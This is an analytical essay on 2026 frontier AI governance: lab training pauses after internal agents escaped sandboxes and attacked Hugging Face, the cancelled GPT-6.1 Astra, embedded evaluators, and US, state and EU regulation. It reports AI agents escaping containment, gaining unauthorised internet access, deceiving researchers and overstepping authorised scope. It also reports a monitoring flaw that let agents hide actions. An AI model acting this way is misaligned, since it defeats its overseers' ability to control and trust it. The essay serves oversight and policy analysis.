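Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have usually seen a model only in its final form, shortly before release. The problems behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier, so a longer final test couldn't have caught them. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates support it.

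The delay calculation assumes that an extra month of testing lowers the risk. In this case the test itself caused the harm, and another month with the same safeguards could have given the agents more opportunities to escape. OpenAI needed to supervise the test more closely and be ready to stop it. Both take computing power and engineers' time, which a company in a hurry may prefer to use for its next product.

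### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He mainly criticized iterative deployment, in which OpenAI strengthens safeguards after release. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to CNA. He wants safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

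OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. By then it had paused training and held models back, although the pauses followed security failures.

Robinson was in a good position to judge whether OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", as he put it. His criticism fits the flattering GPT-4o update better than the Hugging Face attack, which happened inside the company rather than after a release. But OpenAI took a similar approach to its internal tests, extending its strongest monitoring to them only after something had gone wrong.

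AI developers don't have decades of data on failures, as nuclear engineers do, so there is still a case for learning from gradual release. That case is strongest for mistakes a company can reverse, such as giving a model an unsuitable personality, and much weaker for an agent that can break into another company before anyone notices.

### The pauses and the shelved model

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | How long |
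|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | A service that it used to train models | Some training later resumed under tighter controls |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
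| 20 September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the July shutdown, which OpenAI ordered when it discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. The August pause was a response both to the break-in and to early results suggesting that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The pause did not stop all research, as OpenAI acknowledged in September.

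OpenAI says the August work caused significant costs and delays, but it hasn't given a dollar figure. The company also used more computing power for monitoring and set a new rule for alerts. When the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The June alert might have had a different result under that rule.

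The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, despite the improvements OpenAI had made in August. Training stopped for 11 days, which is short compared with the weeks or months it can take to train a new model, but still gives rivals time to catch up.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a clearer sacrifice because the launch was only weeks away. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the cancellation. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it lost only the extra business that a better model would have brought in (m in the delay calculation).

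Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

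### What resumed, and on whose authority

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. Before that, it blocked the models' access to the internet and had teams of AI agents try to escape from the research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and some routes to the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed these problems and improved its ability to detect and shut down unauthorised activity, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

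These results are the best evidence that pausing can help, because engineers used the 11 days to find and fix weaknesses that earlier checks had missed. They also suggest that OpenAI was too confident when it restarted in August.

OpenAI set the conditions for resuming frontier AI training and decided when it had met them. It announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

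OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the model follows users' directions more closely when it writes documents and spreadsheets. That is useful to customers, but it doesn't show that the model will stay within limits on what it may do.

The new model is also riskier in one respect, because it is the first that OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI's restraint in September delayed a more capable model by several weeks but did not stop it.

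### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow down, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

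The AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark called this a step in the right direction but wanted the promises to be legally binding. According to Hindustan Times, some sceptics told the Wall Street Journal that the two companies had financial reasons to delay going public. President Trump said that "negative forces" were warning of dangers that wouldn't happen.

The sceptics' explanation doesn't account for OpenAI's August pause, which came before the essay and delayed a product. But each company stood to gain if its rivals also slowed down, so their support for a common limit is weaker evidence of restraint than one company pausing alone.

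### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic gave six METR employees access on 15 October. They have company computers and office space, and their access to internal systems is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

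| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can remove some details | None |
| Third | Close to an employee's | The same as at the second level | METR |

At the second and third levels, an evaluator can publicly object to a removal without revealing what Anthropic took out. METR had also asked labs to allow private interviews with staff and quick publication. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a lot of control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. The agreement with METR suggests that Anthropic accepted less control than it had wanted.

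Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is right about the scale, since they will have far more documents than they can read, but with access to internal records they can still find problems that outside testers would never see.

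A smaller trial had already taken place at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August to examine how the company monitors its agents. They estimated that only 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of recent actions.

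OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified the fixes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose anything it removed.

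This trial is a good argument for inside access, since testing a finished model couldn't measure how much of a company's activity its monitors cover. It also shows why publication rights matter, because if OpenAI had found the results more embarrassing, outsiders might not have known what was missing.

METR has also called for independent investigations after serious incidents, to examine whether the agents had tried to deceive people, which training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A lab might therefore have to choose between waiting for the findings and resuming work without them.

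### Who pays for the checks

An evaluator who depends on a lab's money may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should neither hold shares in the company they assess nor depend on it financially. METR largely meets that standard. It relies on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, though it accepts free use of their models.

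Anthropic's venture with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to reconcile with the same standard. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand capacity for outside assessment. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

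Anthropic's share averages $200 million a year, about 0.25% of its October run rate. That could pay for many more evaluators than donations do. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a harsh report on a popular model could hurt that business. Critics compare the arrangement to accounting, where companies choose and pay their own auditors. A common fund, with someone other than the lab choosing the evaluator, would reduce this conflict of interest.

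### Making the case before training

Robinson's comparison with nuclear power suggests a different kind of check, the safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK requires safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. The operator has to show why the system is safe, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous.

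Before a lab starts a large training run, it could explain what the model might be able to do, why it couldn't escape, how staff would notice if it tried and who would stop the run. OpenAI did something similar in August when it kept its largest run on hold. It ran smaller experiments first to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to its announcement. But it didn't need to convince anyone outside the company.

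A safety case for the July test would probably have relied on the sandbox, and that part would have been wrong. But a reviewer who asked for proof that the agents had no internet access might have learned what an internal team saw in late May. A safety case depends on the quality of its evidence, and a lab with a launch date has a reason to accept weak evidence.

### Coordination and competition law

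If labs agreed to wait together, each could delay a release without falling as far behind its competitors, but such an agreement may be illegal. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release no new models for three months, a court could treat that as an agreement to restrict supply.

Labs that agreed to a delay together might not be able to defend it by arguing that it made people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

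Labs take less legal risk if each one pauses independently, or if they share safety research without discussing prices and release dates. General statements of support for slowing down, like those in September, are also safer than a timetable, but they don't commit any lab to slowing down. A law that required every lab to meet the same conditions before training would avoid most of this risk because the labs wouldn't need an agreement. Congress could also create an exemption for safety agreements, but it would have to prevent companies from using the exemption to keep prices high or new rivals out.

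### The FTC, the Senate and the states

The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the break-in can't have been the original reason for it. The FTC helps enforce competition law and can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include misleading claims about safety, but it has no general power to approve a model before release.

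In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. A Senate inquiry can bring out documents and testimony and lead to new laws, but it can't fine a company. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and Sabin reports that other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its internal documents. Those documents could show when the executives received the employees' warnings, how they replied and whether a release date affected the decision.

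## Frontier AI laws: what companies lobbied for and what the laws require

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He accuses the company of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of creating a public nuisance, which in California means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

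California's complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of its agents during tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 violations. A court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models, or made it give up profits from unsafe testing, would matter much more than these penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

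Bonta relied on general laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance, although California has had a law specifically for frontier labs, SB 53, since January 2026. SB 53 is much weaker than the bill state legislators first passed in 2024.

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. It would also have needed a yearly outside audit from 2026.

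If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a training run that used $1 billion of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. The bill would therefore have raised L, the part of the harm that the company pays for, even if no victims sued.

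OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta was concerned that developers who publish their models would be liable for what other people did with them. Anthropic first asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading labs.

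Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). His objection was reasonable, because size is a crude measure of danger. But a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold, so how much the bill required of developers probably mattered to him at least as much as how it measured risk.

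### Lighter laws in California and New York

SB 53 puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law doesn't prohibit developers from releasing a dangerous model. Before passing the bill, legislators removed an audit requirement.

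Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI lobbied against it. In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with the state's rules.

In New York, lobbying continued after the legislature voted. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act close to SB 53. The final version has no such ban, and its maximum fines are a tenth of the original amounts. Illinois's SB 315 appears to go further than either law by requiring independent audits of the largest developers.

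| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100m in training costs | Frontier developers; main duties above $500m revenue | Frontier developers; main duties above $500m revenue | AI auditors |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None |
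| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None of its own | None of its own |
| Outside audit | Every year | No | No | Optional for developers |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | None for going without an audit |
| Start | Never took effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Compulsory registration of auditors from January 2029 |

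### Audits that no lab has to buy

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's legal analysis, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, explains that a developer can do business in California without an audit, although CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests that companies must now have one.

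The laws instead regulate the auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who sells AI audits for compliance with state law to register first. Auditors can't have a financial interest likely to affect their judgement or check their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors.

A lab may still want an audit because it can help reduce the lab's liability for harm its AI causes. This gives the lab a good reason to check its model's safeguards properly, but it could also encourage the lab to choose a lenient auditor. If an audit reduces liability without making the model safer, the lab has less to lose by releasing the model early.

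OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it didn't want a separate California audit system while national and international standards were still developing.

Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of their deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq, his order also raises the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier labs and developing a "kill switch" that the government can verify. A way to shut a model down was one of the main requirements of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

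### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

SB 53 makes a lab follow its own safety framework but leaves most of the content to the lab. If a lab promises to run a particular hacking test before every release and then skips it, the attorney general can ask a court to penalise the lab. But if the framework says only that the lab "may consider" the test, the lab can skip it without violating the framework. A lab can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore didn't stop Anthropic in February 2026 from dropping its promise to pause.

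The first public dispute over this rule began the same month, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman announced that it was the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. Midas claimed that OpenAI hadn't put these safeguards in place. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group's own account, describes a pattern of companies putting model releases ahead of their safety commitments when the two conflict.

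OpenAI denied breaking the law. It admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. But it also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests.

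OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the safety report released with the model, but it could have clarified the framework before it needed to rely on that reading. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the side that wrote it. There is a good argument for doing the same here, since otherwise a lab gains by writing vague rules. But a court might hesitate to penalize a lab for breaking an unclear rule.

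Bonta's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it doesn't appear to have announced a decision on the complaint by early December. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place after the Hugging Face break-in in July.

In September, Midas accused OpenAI of three more violations, over GPT-5.6, its preview version and GPT-6 Astra. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Midas found no risk levels of this kind in the reports on the three releases, according to the Romanian site Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. OpenAI replied that it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework,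 which remains the basis of its approach.

This second complaint looks stronger because anyone can check whether a report contains a risk level, while the first depends on the meaning of one sentence. According to Midas, the Preparedness Framework also has no separate assessment of loss of control. Even three violations at the maximum of $1 million each would cost OpenAI only what it took in every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law is more likely to influence a company of that size through bad publicity, or through evidence that claimants can use in larger cases, than through fines.

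### Protection for employees who report danger

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a lab has followed its framework, so SB 53 also protects some employees who report problems. A lab can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

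The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a safety team would probably qualify, but a salesperson who saw a colleague's alarming message might not. The law also can't make executives act on a warning like the one two OpenAI employees say they gave before the July break-in.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Companies that provide these models must document them, give information to businesses that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

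The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties go further than SB 53's, because a company can't meet them merely by publishing a weak plan and following it.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the Act. For example, it gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral signed the code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses must still obey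 the Act and prove in some other way that it does.

In the same month, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to suspend major parts of the Act for two years. The Commission said there would be no pause, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which delayed some of the rules.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 Omnibus |
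|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The companies won a substantial delay, but it does not cover the rules that matter most to a frontier lab. The Omnibus also added a ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels.

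### The Commission's first information requests

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from labs and test their models itself. The Commission can also fine a lab, restrict a model or order it off the EU market.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. Some of the requests concerned safety and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

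In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests about the summer's break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also reports Virkkunen's warning that fierce competition could lead companies to release products without enough testing.

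Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official answered that the Act applies if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The exemption is a weaker defence for Sol, because OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June.

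The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations and how the companies have changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed people, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was studying the replies.

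The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. Anthropic's maximum therefore depends heavily on when the Commission decides.

| Turnover used | Amount | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, for a fine in 2026 | nearly $4.6bn | about $138m |
| 2026, for a fine in 2027, if the fourth quarter matches the third | about $50bn | about $1.5bn |
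| A full year at the October 2026 run rate | $81bn | about $2.4bn |

A fine in 2027 could therefore be as large as Anthropic's book settlement, or 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The Commission would probably impose less than the maximum in a first case, especially one where its authority is in doubt.

### Lobbying and election money

The labs have greatly increased their spending on federal lobbying, from a low starting point. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent roughly $3 million in 2025, compared with more than $26 million for Meta.

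Far more money went into the 2026 elections, mainly through super PACs, political funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

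| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8m against him | $15m for him |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, written before two of Leading the Future's races were called. The fund's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power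 in the Midterms*.

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary and blamed AI "oligarchs". But Public First spent almost twice as much to help him as its rival did to defeat him, so money alone can't explain the result. The campaign against him may still have made other legislators more cautious about regulating AI.

Brockman gave the money personally, so Leading the Future's position isn't necessarily OpenAI's, but the company's president still funded a campaign against the writer of a safety law. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that he and his wife gave $50 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns. In September he withdrew a further $25 million gift to the Leading the Future network.

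Wiener won a seat in the House of Representatives with Public First's help. Democrats also took control of both houses of Congress, and several of them have promised to investigate technology companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Attempts to override state laws

Companies that dislike a state law can also ask the federal government to override, or "preempt", it. Congress can do this by passing a law, but several attempts since 2025 have failed or stalled.

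| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republican plans to block enforcement of state AI laws | Congress didn't adopt them |
| December 2025 | A presidential order to sue states and withhold some broadband funds | In force, but it can't cancel a state law |
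| March 2026 | A White House plan for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | No law |
| June 2026 | A House draft with a three-year override | 203 state legislators objected |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules can override state AI laws | Still a proposal in late November |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill to bar new state duties on developers in three areas | One sponsor now wants to let stricter state laws stand |

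Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) describes the November attempt, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the June draft. The FRONTIER Act addresses openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports, which make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed in November to make it a minimum standard. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), this would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force.

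Pressure on the states has worked better than legislation. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia, similar to SB 53, was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May, after xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it but before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

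### The White House accord

The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. In June 2026, the president ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. On 29 September, he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and with Brockman for OpenAI. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

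Each company promised to:

- monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking;
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
- bring in an independent auditor or evaluator;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight.

The accord is broader than SB 53 in that it includes an outside check. But it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and it has no penalties. It says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

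Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards, and its board committee "will aim to" meet by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A separate government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February.

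These dates make the accord easier to check than a general promise, but the companies still choose the auditor and write the standards. OpenAI and Anthropic had already let some outside evaluators into their labs, so the accord may have more effect on the other signatories.

### Small firms, conflicting rules and China

Critics of the state laws argue that compliance costs hurt small companies most. A large lab can pay for safety staff, monitoring and committees, but a start-up may have to take engineers away from its product. OpenAI made this argument to Newsom in 2025. However, the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The objection would be stronger if a future law set a lower threshold, or if large labs made their smaller suppliers meet the same standards.

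A second objection is that companies could face 50 different sets of rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, gives the example of online safety laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data needed to do them. Those requirements do conflict, but the frontier laws are easier to reconcile. A lab that has 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states within 72 hours.

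Schruers's group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. It covers all state AI laws, so it can't show what SB 53 costs.

The companies also cite competition from China. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that state rules could slow American labs while Chinese ones caught up. This argument is reasonable against a law that stops training or delays a release for months, but much less convincing against a requirement to publish a safety plan, since the leading US labs were already publishing theirs. The EU's rules also apply to Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU.

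### Why a large lab might want regulation

In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against. It wanted the law to require monitoring and better security while a model is still being trained or tested. In September, it asked Congress to adopt national safety requirements.

OpenAI had already started building these safeguards, and a law would make its rivals pay for them too. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could create a "moat" around established labs, but that the protections might also be necessary.

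A less cynical explanation is that a rule binding every lab reduces what each one loses by waiting (m in the delay calculation), so a lab that wants to be careful should support such a rule. Anthropic's support for regulation fits this explanation, but it also suits a company that markets itself as the careful choice.

Whether a lab supports duties it doesn't already meet is a better guide to its motives. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support even though the bill would have required it to undergo yearly audits. SB 53 required much less of the company, because it already published a safety framework. OpenAI backed SB 813 and AB 1405, which don't require it to hire an auditor, but it also asked for compulsory monitoring during training, which would bind it as well as its competitors.

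The California and New York bills lost their bans on releasing dangerous models and their much larger fines after companies lobbied against these provisions. The remaining provisions mostly require companies to publish a plan, follow it and report serious accidents. The largest labs didn't get everything they wanted, and they often disagreed with one another.
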